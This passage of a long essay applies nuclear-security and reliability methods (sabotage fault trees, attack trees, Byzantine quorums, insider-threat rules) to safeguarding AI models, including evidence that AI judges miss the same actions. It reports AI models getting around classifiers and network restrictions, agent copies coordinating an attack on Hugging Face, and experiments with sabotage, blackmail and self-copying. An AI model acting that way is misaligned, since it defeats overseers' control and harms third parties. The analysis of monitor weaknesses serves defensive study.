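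Varnado and Whitehead anticipated some of this. They warned that a PRA omits events too unlikely to happen by chance, and told analysts to also check the analyses of similar plants and reason backwards from each safety function. But they recommended starting from the PRA, and advised against relying mainly on backward reasoning if the safety documents were adequate. Williams and colleagues would build the method around a top-down diagram of the plant's necessary functions. That should find more missing events, though the people who draw the diagram still have to think of the functions.

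Timing is a second complaint. Varnado and Ortiz acknowledged that the order of the acts matters in some scenarios and that their trees did not represent it. They assumed the saboteur would always act in the worst possible order. *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, a proposal by Cohn, Sandt and colleagues from Sandia and Ohio State University, adds that the method does not cover events after an intruder has sabotaged a vital area. Security analysts assume damage to the reactor core is then imminent, even if equipment elsewhere in the plant could do the job of what was sabotaged. In the pumping example, they would treat the loss of pump room 1 as the loss of the water, although pump B might still be running.

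The assumption follows from the way a minimal path set works, because there is a scenario that needs only pump room 1 and unprotected places. It errs towards caution and so wastes effort. Cohn and colleagues propose simulating the reactor's response over time to find the combinations of acts that would realistically damage the core. A plant could use such a model to concentrate on fewer places, but it would then depend on the simulation being right about how much time the plant has.

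A third criticism, made by Sandt and Williams (2022) in *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications*, is that only a release of radiation counts as the top event. They cite a break-in at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, where the intruders did not reach the vital areas, and an attack on unused fuel at the Surry power station in Virginia, where the fuel was not in a mandatory vital area. Both incidents still had consequences for the operators. This is a fault in how analysts have used the method more than in the method itself, since they could draw a second tree with a different top event. However, it is easy to overlook, because a plant that has blocked every scenario in its tree may appear secure.

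Even when radiation is the right concern, the usual top event may be too coarse. Analysts generally use damage to the reactor core as the top event, which Williams and colleagues describe as assuming that all core damage is equal. The tree then leaves out equipment that would contain the radiation afterwards, even though that equipment could make the difference between a small release and a large one.

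Evans (2020), in *Using Vital Area Identification Insights in Sabotage Security Effectiveness Evaluation*, identifies a drawback of replacing acts with places. The shorter list leaves out the individual equipment in each room, and analysts who collect possible acts one room at a time may believe that acts in different rooms are independent, even though two systems in separate rooms may both depend on a third. In the example, the switchgear room is in the tree only because the analyst knew that it powered both pumps.

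Sandt and Williams also suggest ranking places without probabilities, by counting how many cut sets each place appears in. But in the pumping example, the valve room, the switchgear room and each pump room all appear in exactly one cut set, so they rank equally, even though an intruder could succeed by entering just the valve room or just the switchgear room, but would otherwise have to enter both pump rooms. Sandt and Williams recognise that the count leaves out everything else about a place, and suggest combining it with a measure of the consequences.

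### Attack trees and their costs

Computer security has its own version of the sabotage tree. In *Attack Trees* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and ways of achieving it below, joined by AND and OR. In his example, a thief could open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or having arranged for it to be badly installed. Ways of learning the combination included bribing the owner.

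Schneier gave each basic step a cost instead of a probability. An OR gate takes the lowest cost below it, because the thief needs only one method, and an AND gate adds the costs below it. With his invented figures, the cheapest attack was cutting the safe open, for $10,000, and the cheapest without special equipment was bribing the owner, for $20,000. The owner can compare these figures with what a thief could afford or would hope to gain. Costs are easier to defend than probabilities of attack because they depend on the task, not on the attacker's intentions.

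Adding up an attacker's effort gate by gate gives the wrong total when one act causes two failures. Suppose that getting into either pump room takes 40 units of effort, the switchgear room 50 and the valve room 100. An analyst working up the pumping tree gate by gate finds that the easier way to stop each pump is to enter its room, and adds 40 and 40 to get 80. But entering the switchgear room takes only 50 and stops both pumps. To get the right answer, the analyst must first reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. Adding gate by gate is the same mistake as multiplying miss rates.

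*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) combines Schneier's attack trees with ordinary fault trees. A basic event in an attack-fault tree can be an accident or a step in an attack, so a cut set can contain both "pump A breaks down" and "an intruder enters pump room 2", a pairing that vital area analysts may leave out. The attack steps also have durations and costs, and software simulates the tree to find, for example, which attack is most likely to succeed within a given time and budget. This partly addresses the complaint about timing.

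To run the simulation, however, the analyst must put the probabilities back. A plant can measure some of them by testing, such as the chance that an intruder gets through a door within ten minutes. That chance depends on the door as well as the intruder. The chance that the intruder attacks on the day pump A is broken is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the intruder knows.

### Sets of components that may fail together

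Distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate over a network, can model faults without listing specific acts or assigning probabilities. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must agree on whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different false messages to different parts of the system. Engineers who design for such faults do not ask why a component misbehaves, so the theory covers both sabotage and accidents.

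Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat", one of them is lying and he cannot tell which. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the majority. In general, $n$ components that exchange ordinary messages can reach agreement despite $f$ faulty ones only if

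$$n > 3f.$$

The same condition appears when a group of $n$ servers, up to $f$ of them faulty, stores data that nobody can forge. A user can wait for replies from only $n - f$ servers, because the faulty ones may never answer. Any two groups of that size share at least $n - 2f$ servers. For a reader to be sure of finding what a writer stored, at least one of the shared servers must be working correctly, so $n - 2f$ must be greater than $f$.

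Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, replaced the number $f$ with a list of fail-prone sets, each a set of components that might be faulty at the same time. For unforgeable data, the condition becomes that no three fail-prone sets together include every component. Suppose one person administers three of seven servers. The rule $n > 3f$ allows for only two faulty servers out of seven, so it gives no assurance if all three are faulty. If an engineer lists those three as one fail-prone set and each of the other four servers as its own set, any three sets include at most five of the seven servers. The system can then withstand a corrupt administrator, but the list no longer allows for two of the other servers failing together.

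A room in the sabotage tree corresponds to a fail-prone set. The switchgear room represents the set of both pumps, and each pump room represents a set of one. Malkhi and Reiter take the list of fail-prone sets as given, whereas vital area analysts must work it out from the building.

The factor of three applies to components that must agree with one another. If any one safeguard can block a harmful action alone, as in the three-safeguard tree, one sound safeguard is enough, so the only condition is that no fail-prone set contains them all. If several monitors vote and something trustworthy counts the votes, a majority must be sound, so $n > 2f$. Lamport and colleagues also showed that generals can cope with any number of traitors if their signatures on messages cannot be forged. An engineer who applied $n > 3f$ without checking how the safeguards combine might install more than necessary.

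Adding components helps only if it does not also enlarge the fail-prone sets. Four servers running the same program, or four copies of one AI model, satisfy $n > 3f$ for one fault, but a flaw they share is a fault in all four. The theorem's guarantee holds if the list of fail-prone sets is correct, but the engineer has to get that list from somewhere else.

### Acts that nobody thought of

All these methods depend on the analyst's imagination, but omissions harm some more than others. A sabotage tree needs a complete list of places much more than a complete list of acts. In the pumping example, if the analyst overlooks a way to wreck pump A from inside pump room 1, the result doesn't change, because the tree already contains that room and protecting it blocks every act that requires being there. This is why Varnado and Whitehead stop the analysis at "pump disabled".

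Leaving a place out of the tree does more damage. Suppose someone could flood pump room 1 from a drainage corridor that is not in the tree, so that the corridor and pump room 2 form another cut set. If the plant protects the valve room, the switchgear room and pump room 1, an intruder can use the corridor and pump room 2 without meeting any protection. If the plant had protected pump room 2 instead of pump room 1, it would have blocked this route by luck. Protecting all four rooms would also have blocked it, but the analysis rated that as unnecessary. By finding the smallest set, the analyst removed the spare protection that might have covered the mistake.

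The sabotage tree supports the claim that an adversary within the design basis threat cannot cause a release if kept out of the protected places. A single overlooked route makes that claim false.

Analysts try to prevent such mistakes by walking through the plant. In Hockert and Beck's procedure, a team takes the drawings into each area, and a member of the security staff leads a discussion of how someone could disable the equipment there and from where. The team looks for connections that are often hard to see in drawings, such as drains and air ducts. Varnado and Ortiz hoped that analysts would be unlikely to miss an act if they adapted a standard tree for their type of reactor to the plant. The cooling tower example suggests that this was optimistic, since an omission in a standard tree can carry over to every plant.

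Walking through a plant works as well as it does because it has few enough rooms to visit them all. Someone could check an AI model's accounts and permissions in the same way, but could not check everything the model might persuade a person to do for it.

If its costs are right, an attack tree that omits a method can overestimate the cost of the cheapest attack but not underestimate it, because the thief can use any method in the tree as well as any its author missed. A safe whose cheapest known attack costs $10,000 may therefore still be vulnerable to a thief with $5,000.

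Fail-prone sets hold up best against unforeseen methods. If an engineer has allowed for any two of seven servers to be faulty, the guarantee holds whether they are compromised by a virus, a bribe or a method nobody has heard of. It is lost if a single cause reaches a third server. The engineer does not need to foresee how that would happen, but does need evidence about the components to justify believing that it will not.

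## What insider-threat protection adds

Nuclear security specialists define an insider as someone who uses their authorised access to cause harm. They protect against insiders differently from intruders, because locks and guards do little to stop people who work behind them. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. A misaligned AI model would be in a similar position to an insider, because the company that runs it has given it accounts, tools and a role in the work.

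### Access, authority and knowledge

The main international guidance is the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020), which revises a 2008 guide. The IAEA defines an insider as an adversary with authorised access to a nuclear facility, a transport operation or sensitive information. Insiders may also have authority over colleagues, and they know how the safeguards work. Specialists usually sort insiders by what they are prepared to do: passive insiders only give information to someone else, while active insiders take part in theft or sabotage, with or without violence.

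These categories determine which basic events in a fault tree an insider can cause. A passive insider causes none directly, but can tell an intruder when a gap will open. A non-violent insider can cause any event their job puts within reach, as long as nobody is watching. A violent insider can do so even with a colleague present, by overpowering the colleague.

Each of the usual safeguards changes a different part of the tree.

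| Safeguard | Intended change in the fault tree |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness checks, before and after hiring | Lower the probability that a given person is an insider |
| Limits on access | Remove basic events that the person could have caused |
| Limits on knowledge | Make it less likely that an insider recognises a gap |
| Separation of duties, which splits a task between jobs | Replace one person's act with acts by two people |
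| Two-person rule, which forbids working alone | Add a second insider, or an inattentive colleague, to the cut set |
| Searches and monitoring | Lower the miss rate once an act is under way |

Take a vault from which one person working alone could remove material, and suppose that one employee in a thousand is an insider. The cut set has one member, with a probability of $10^{-3}$. Under the two-person rule, the theft also needs a second insider or an honest colleague who overlooks it. If the second person is an insider with an independent probability of 0.001, and an honest colleague overlooks the theft one time in twenty, the probability is

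$$10^{-3} \times (0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.05) \approx 5 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Nearly all of this probability comes from inattention. But the chances that each person is an insider are not independent. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes. If the second person is an insider in a tenth of the cases where the first one is, the probability rises to about $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, and collusion accounts for two thirds of it. The 10 per cent plays the role of β in a common-cause failure model, and it is about nine times the NRC's value for a pair of motor-driven pumps. The figure is only a rough guide, since the database covers many kinds of crime.

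Many nuclear security systems are designed to protect against only one insider. Bunn and Sagan describe a survey of nuclear security experts in which most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat and none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

### How people defeat the rules

One of Bunn and Sagan's cases shows how a single cause can make both guards in a pair fail. In 1984, after the Indian government's assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, Indira Gandhi's security officers responded to death threats by adding guards at her residence, with outside attackers in mind. Two of her Sikh bodyguards, one a long-serving favourite and the other a new arrival, shot her. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan says that the two had conspired to be on duty together.

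The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland would open its vault only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. No trustworthiness check would have helped, because neither manager meant to steal. An analyst who multiplied two small probabilities of dishonesty would have missed the possibility that a gang could coerce both managers at once.

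Other cases resemble the adaptive model that waits for a gap. A Russian institute had two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, in the hallway to a store of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive American one, so staff switched it off. Every insider knew that a theft was less likely to be detected on that day. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, could search the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him.

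Insiders can also compromise the tests of a safeguard. At Y-12, the US nuclear weapons site, managers of the guard contractor told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. Some participants said that the defenders had also disabled the sensors that recorded hits on them. The company earned ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses. An analyst who estimated a miss rate from those results would have made the same mistake as a developer who relies on tests that the model recognises.

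### More guards, more insiders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards around US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure, and he identified three ways extra protection can backfire.

An added component can cause common-mode failure by bringing a new way of disabling all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. He assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines too, for example by starting a fire. If each engine fails with a small probability $p$, an aircraft with one engine crashes with probability $p$. With two engines the probability is about $0.8p$, almost all of it from violent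 failures, and with three it is about $1.2p$. Two engines are therefore safer than one or three. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

A guard who is an insider can cause a disaster, just as an engine that catches fire can. Suppose that outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of attacking a site in a given year, and that each guard independently has an even chance of stopping them. Suppose also that each guard has a 0.05 per cent chance of being an insider who could cause the disaster alone. These figures are invented, like those in the AI example. The table gives chances in 10,000 per year. Its last column assumes that a two-person rule stops all insiders except the one in ten who have an accomplice.

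| Guards | Outsiders succeed | An insider succeeds | Total | Total with a two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 | not possible |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 26 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 50 | 5 |

Without the two-person rule, total risk is lowest with four guards, and ten guards are almost as bad as one. Each guard halves the remaining risk from outsiders but adds a fixed amount of risk from insiders, so insiders eventually account for most of the total. With the rule, the best number of guards is seven, and the lowest total risk is about a sixth as high.

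Guards commit a large share of insider crime. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

### Shirking and overcompensation

The other two effects do not require a traitor. Sagan calls one of them social shirking, in which people make less effort when they believe that others will do the work. This does not happen with pumps, which have no beliefs about their backups. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) suggests NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example. It crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it.

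Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the system seems safer. Sagan blames it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen a rubber seal in the booster rocket, but a NASA official reminded managers that there was a second seal behind it. The managers withdrew their support for a delay, and the cold affected both seals. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch or the gradual acceptance of small deviations, so the example is open to dispute.

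In a fault tree, shirking raises the miss rates of the existing safeguards whenever someone adds another, so those rates have to be measured again. At an AI company, for example, reviewers could check an action less carefully if they know that an automated monitor has already passed it. Overcompensation doesn't change the miss rates, but it increases the number of attempts or the harm each one can do, as when a company adds a monitor and then lets the model handle payments.

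Norman adds a fourth effect: dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors. Claude Opus 5 similarly tried to get around classifiers and network restrictions, apparently to finish users' tasks.

### Bunn's reply and a simulation

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards are not independent components and added his own reasons why more guards might provide less security. A site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, or check new recruits less carefully and so be more likely to hire an insider. But he pointed out that Sagan had shown only that the effects he described could exist, not that they were strong enough to matter.

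Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, which brings it to zero with six guards. Bunn tried other assumptions. In two of them, each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a constant, 0.85 in one and 0.95 in the other. In another, a lone guard at a large site is 10 per cent effective, but each new colleague raises everyone's effectiveness by a fifth until there are ten. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from Bunn's description.

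| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each | Times 1.2 each, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Bunn finds Sagan's version the least plausible, since many experienced organisations employ large guard forces. He adds that effectiveness might rise with numbers, because a force that expected to win would be more likely to fight. Guards at some US plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be outgunned.

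He answers the insider point by arguing that a larger force can withstand one guard changing sides. If five guards face three attackers and one guard joins the attackers, the fight is four against four. With twenty guards, it is nineteen against four. A larger force also has enough people to apply the two-person rule, shown in the last column of the earlier table. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes.

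Neither argument establishes how many guards a site needs. Bunn proposed measuring the effect of guard numbers in the mock attacks that US plants already undergo, in which both sides carry laser weapons. Bunn also proposed having independent teams design the exercises.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three effects in a simulation and found support for two. In the conference version of the paper, managers start with eight guards where ten are needed, and keep hiring while security looks inadequate. With no side effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there. Ghaffarzadegan then assumes that the managers can supervise only ten guards properly, and that the chance of infiltration per guard rises twentyfold when the force exceeds that number by a fifth. Security rises at first, then falls before reaching the target. The managers respond by hiring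 more guards, which lowers security further.

In the simulation, shirking alone only wasted money, but it made infiltration worse because the managers hired more people to compensate. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but over a longer period it led managers to take on new risky facilities until infiltration could do serious damage, no matter how weak the terrorists were at first. Security recovered when the managers expanded supervision along with the guard force.

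The simulation shows how the effects interact, but it is weak evidence that they happen. Ghaffarzadegan chose the infiltration rates himself, and most of the decline comes from the sharp rise he built into them. The advice to expand supervision as the number of people grows is more robust, because it follows from any model in which unsupervised people are easier to recruit. The same advice applies to a company that runs thousands more AI agents, which would need to expand its monitoring too.

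### The case for treating AI models as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, make the most direct case for extending these methods to AI. Their memorandum, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, covers models that governments and their contractors use. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, and argue that AI models now meet both.

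There is strong evidence that models have such access. The US military has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. As evidence that models could take harmful actions, Pistillo and colleagues rely mainly on experiments in which models sabotaged work, blackmailed people, leaked information or tried to copy themselves. They acknowledge that models may not behave in use as they do in adversarial tests, but add that occasional anomalies have already occurred outside the laboratory.

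The US government's definition of insider threat covers harm that someone causes "wittingly or unwittingly", whereas the IAEA's covers only malicious acts. Bunn and Sagan criticised the IAEA's wording because it draws attention away from people who cause harm through terrible judgement. A developer who adopts the broader definition can treat a model as an insider without first settling whether it has intentions. The developer would then define the basic event in a fault tree by what the model does.

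Pistillo and colleagues' strongest point is that most US insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency could follow all of them without making anyone responsible for monitoring the AI model that reads its files. They call for tests designed around each use, continuous monitoring, and control measures that would prevent harm even if a model evaded the tests and monitoring. They also want agencies to specify in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access. Agencies could do all of this even if AI models turned out to resemble human staff only loosely. The memorandum also makes the stronger claim that the risks from AI models and human insiders are "functionally indistinguishable", which is harder to defend.

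*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) is more cautious. Martin used to head the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They divide safeguards into those applied before an organisation trusts someone and those applied afterwards, and look for an AI equivalent of each. They also warn that personnel security rests on limited evidence. A developer who copies its procedures may therefore adopt some that nobody has shown to work even on people.

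### Checks, tests and deterrence

Before hiring, an employer can check a candidate's criminal record, debts and past jobs. Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalents for an AI model. They suggest that the documents developers publish about a model could serve as a kind of CV, and that a body such as AISI might one day keep a register of models' misconduct. Such a record would be weaker evidence about a model's successor than a person's record is about that person.

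Background checks have limits even for people. Sagan describes one as a snapshot, and Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders became threats after joining. A model cannot become disaffected over years as a person can, because its weights stay fixed until the developer changes them. Its behaviour can still change with the instructions and data it receives. Martin and Mercer give the example of well-meaning staff who gradually edit a model's instructions until it behaves badly.

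A developer can make up for the missing history with repeated tests. If a model takes none of 3,000 simulated chances to steal, and the trials are independent, its true rate of theft in such trials is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate applies to real use only if the model could not tell the trials apart from real work. The test of the guards at Y-12 did not meet that condition.

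Deterrence works on people because they fear prison or dismissal, but nobody knows whether any comparable threat would influence a model. A company could threaten to withdraw a misbehaving model, but if the model cared about that, it would also have a reason to hide its misbehaviour. Martin and Mercer instead propose deterring outsiders by convincing them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail.

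Such manipulation is the closest parallel to the Northern Bank robbery. Someone may be able to redirect an AI model by slipping instructions into the material it reads, much as the robbers controlled bank staff by kidnapping their families. If many copies read the same material, one message could reach all of them, even if the model's own disposition is sound. The developer therefore needs separate basic events for outside manipulation and misalignment, and trustworthiness tests do little to lower the probability of manipulation.

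### Access that a developer can remove

Among insider-threat protections, limits on access carry over best to AI models. People tend to accumulate access as they change jobs, because nobody cancels their old permissions, and they remember what they have seen. A developer can give a model credentials for a single task, let them expire when it ends, and start the next session without any memory of the last. If the model has no credentials for the payment system, the analyst can delete every cut set in which it makes a payment directly. This doesn't depend on the probability that the model is misaligned, so it holds even if every estimate of the model's disposition is wrong.

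The deletion is exact only if the restriction works as written. Martin and Mercer doubt that access controls are ever completely secure, and expect a determined insider to find a way around them. A model might also persuade a manager to extend its permissions, or get a colleague to make the payment. The analyst has to keep those routes in the tree. Companies also have a commercial reason to give AI models more access than they would give a person, because they use the models to process large volumes of data.

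Limits on what an insider knows transfer less well to AI models, because a company cannot remove what a model learnt in training. Martin and Mercer point out that the model may have learnt about every known insider case.

### Copies and the two-person rule

The two-person rule does not work when copies of one model replace the people, because copies share a disposition. Bunn's argument that one traitor among twenty guards makes little difference also fails for copies, because all twenty might be traitors.

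Sagan's argument also changes, this time in the developer's favour, because adding a copy does not add another chance of recruiting a traitor. But copies can cooperate without anyone intending it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so a developer should not count on separate instances to restrain one another.

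A copy can still catch honest mistakes if it does not make the same ones, but to protect against misalignment, the reviewer has to be different from the model. Suppose again that a model has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, and would then submit a harmful change to a company's software. Review by a copy leaves the chance of harm at 1 per cent, whereas a person who misses a fifth of harmful changes would reduce it to 0.2 per cent. That person will miss more than a fifth if the model submits hundreds of changes a day. Before protesters broke into Y-12 in 2012, a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had largely stopped checking them.

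Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, much as colleagues do. If the reviewing model has its own independent 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, and misses a tenth of harmful changes when it is not, the chance of harm is

$$0.01 \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1) \approx 0.0011.$$

The risk is about one-ninth of what it would be with a copy, and nearly all of it comes from an honest reviewer overlooking the change.

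The developer should let the reviewing model block changes but not make them. If it could also make changes, the second vendor's model would be another insider able to cause harm alone, and the chance that at least one model with that ability is misaligned would rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. With only a veto, it can make the system less useful but cannot add a single-member cut set. The calculation also assumes that models from different companies become misaligned independently and overlook different things, although their developers may train them on much the same text with similar methods.

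## Evidence on whether different safeguards fail together

The methods described so far differ on when two safeguards count as separate. An analyst drawing a sabotage tree treats two pumps as separate if no single room gives access to both, while one using a common-cause failure model assumes a shared cause even when nobody can name it. Martin and Mercer suggest that AI models from different vendors could check one another, which works best if the models have different blind spots. Researchers have run experiments on parts of this question, first with ordinary software and recently with safeguards for AI models.

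### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Separately written versions, unlike copies of one program, should contain different mistakes, so if one of three versions is wrong, the other two should outvote it. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

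In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working independently, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for the problem they had set.

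This experiment had few apparent coupling factors beyond the shared specification and the programmers' similar training. Programmers are trying the method again because AI models can write many versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. Versions written by one AI model may have more in common than those written by 27 people.

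### How difficulty alone produces joint failure

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985 that needs no shared mistake. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly written version fails on input $x$. If two teams work separately, their versions both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because the failures are independent for any one input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

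$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $E$ is the average and $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance. The first term is the product that an analyst gets by assuming independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two versions therefore fail together more often than the product suggests whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams never had any contact.

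The same applies to safeguards. Suppose that half of all harmful actions are obvious and a safeguard misses 2 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and it misses 18 per cent. Its overall miss rate is 10 per cent. Two independently built safeguards of this kind would together let through 1.64 per cent of harmful actions, rather than the 1 per cent found by multiplying their overall miss rates. The earlier mixture of ordinary errors and deliberate attempts fits the same model, with the deliberate attempts as the hard inputs.

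Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams develop by different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. With difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the chance that both fail is

$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. If a second safeguard works on a different principle, and misses 18 per cent of obvious actions and 2 per cent of subtle ones, both safeguards miss only 0.36 per cent of actions, about a third of the figure for independent safeguards. Two safeguards can therefore do better than independent ones, but only if the actions that are hard for one are easy for the other. The same actions may still be hard for two safeguards that look very different.

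Both models assume that inputs arrive at random. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) considered inputs supplied by an attacker. They argued that a probabilistic approach is valid for security too, and that basic insights from reliability modelling apply to the design of defences such as intrusion detection. An attacker who knows which actions are hard to catch will choose those, which makes the covariance matter more.

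| Two safeguards, each with a 10% miss rate | Both miss an obvious action | Both miss a subtle action | Random action | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% | 3.24% |
| Different kinds | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

With two safeguards of different kinds, the attacker gains nothing by choosing between obvious and subtle actions, but does gain by finding a third kind of action that both safeguards usually miss. If one action in a thousand is of that kind, and each safeguard misses 90 per cent of them, the average success rate for random actions rises only from 0.36 to 0.44 per cent, but the attacker's best choice succeeds 81 per cent of the time.

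Diversity can also bring new risks. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, consider both the adversary's effort and the supply chain. A developer who buys each safeguard from a different company has more suppliers who could be hostile, which is a version of Sagan's problem with extra guards.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

Many companies now check each action that an AI agent proposes before it takes effect. They often combine fixed rules, which look for patterns in the action's text, with one or more AI judges, which are language models asked whether the action is safe. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured whether these safeguards miss the same actions. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. It included a set of 174 fixed rules and four AI judges, one from OpenAI and three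 from Anthropic. No adversary adapted to the safeguards during the test.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. In a common-cause failure model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.46, three times the highest value in the NRC's tables. The fixed rules missed about 12 per cent of the actions that the judge missed, close to their overall miss rate.

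Yang also expressed each result as the number of independent safeguards that would do equally well. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent safeguards, and the rules with one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were equivalent to 1.26. Martin and Mercer's suggestion may still protect against one vendor's model being misaligned, which Yang did not test. But a developer who follows it should not expect the vendors' models to overlook different things.

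A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. When Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud services, their miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but the new rules caught none of the actions that at least three of the judges had missed. An analyst who multiplied miss rates would have predicted a fifth fewer joint misses.

These figures also depend on what counts as a miss, because a judge could refer an action to a human reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it. OpenAI's judge, GPT-5.5, did so for 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8 per cent if it did not, and the choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. For a fault tree, the analyst has to decide whether a human reviewer is there to receive the referral, and if so, give the reviewer a miss rate too. (The figures for the extended rules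 and for the number of independent safeguards count a referral as a miss, while those in the table count it as a catch.)

The result for rules and judges is encouraging but not firm. It rests on seven joint misses, which are compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. The data did not meet the standard Yang had set in advance for claiming that the rules and judges fail independently. All three collections of actions came from the project that built the rules, which had used one of them to tune the rules. On the collection least like the others, which concerned cloud services and software supply chains, the rules missed 52.9 per cent. On dangerous commands collected by another team, the failures of the rules and judges were only about midway between complete dependence and independence.

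Yang warns that developers facing an adaptive attacker cannot rely on the result at all. The distinction between fixed rules and language-model judges is still useful for design, because a fixed rule does not depend on a model's judgement and so cannot share all of a judge's weaknesses.

### Three questions about a set of safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model with published weights, and ran adaptive, automated attacks meant to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. The adversary was an outsider trying to get past both the model and its safeguards, not the model itself.

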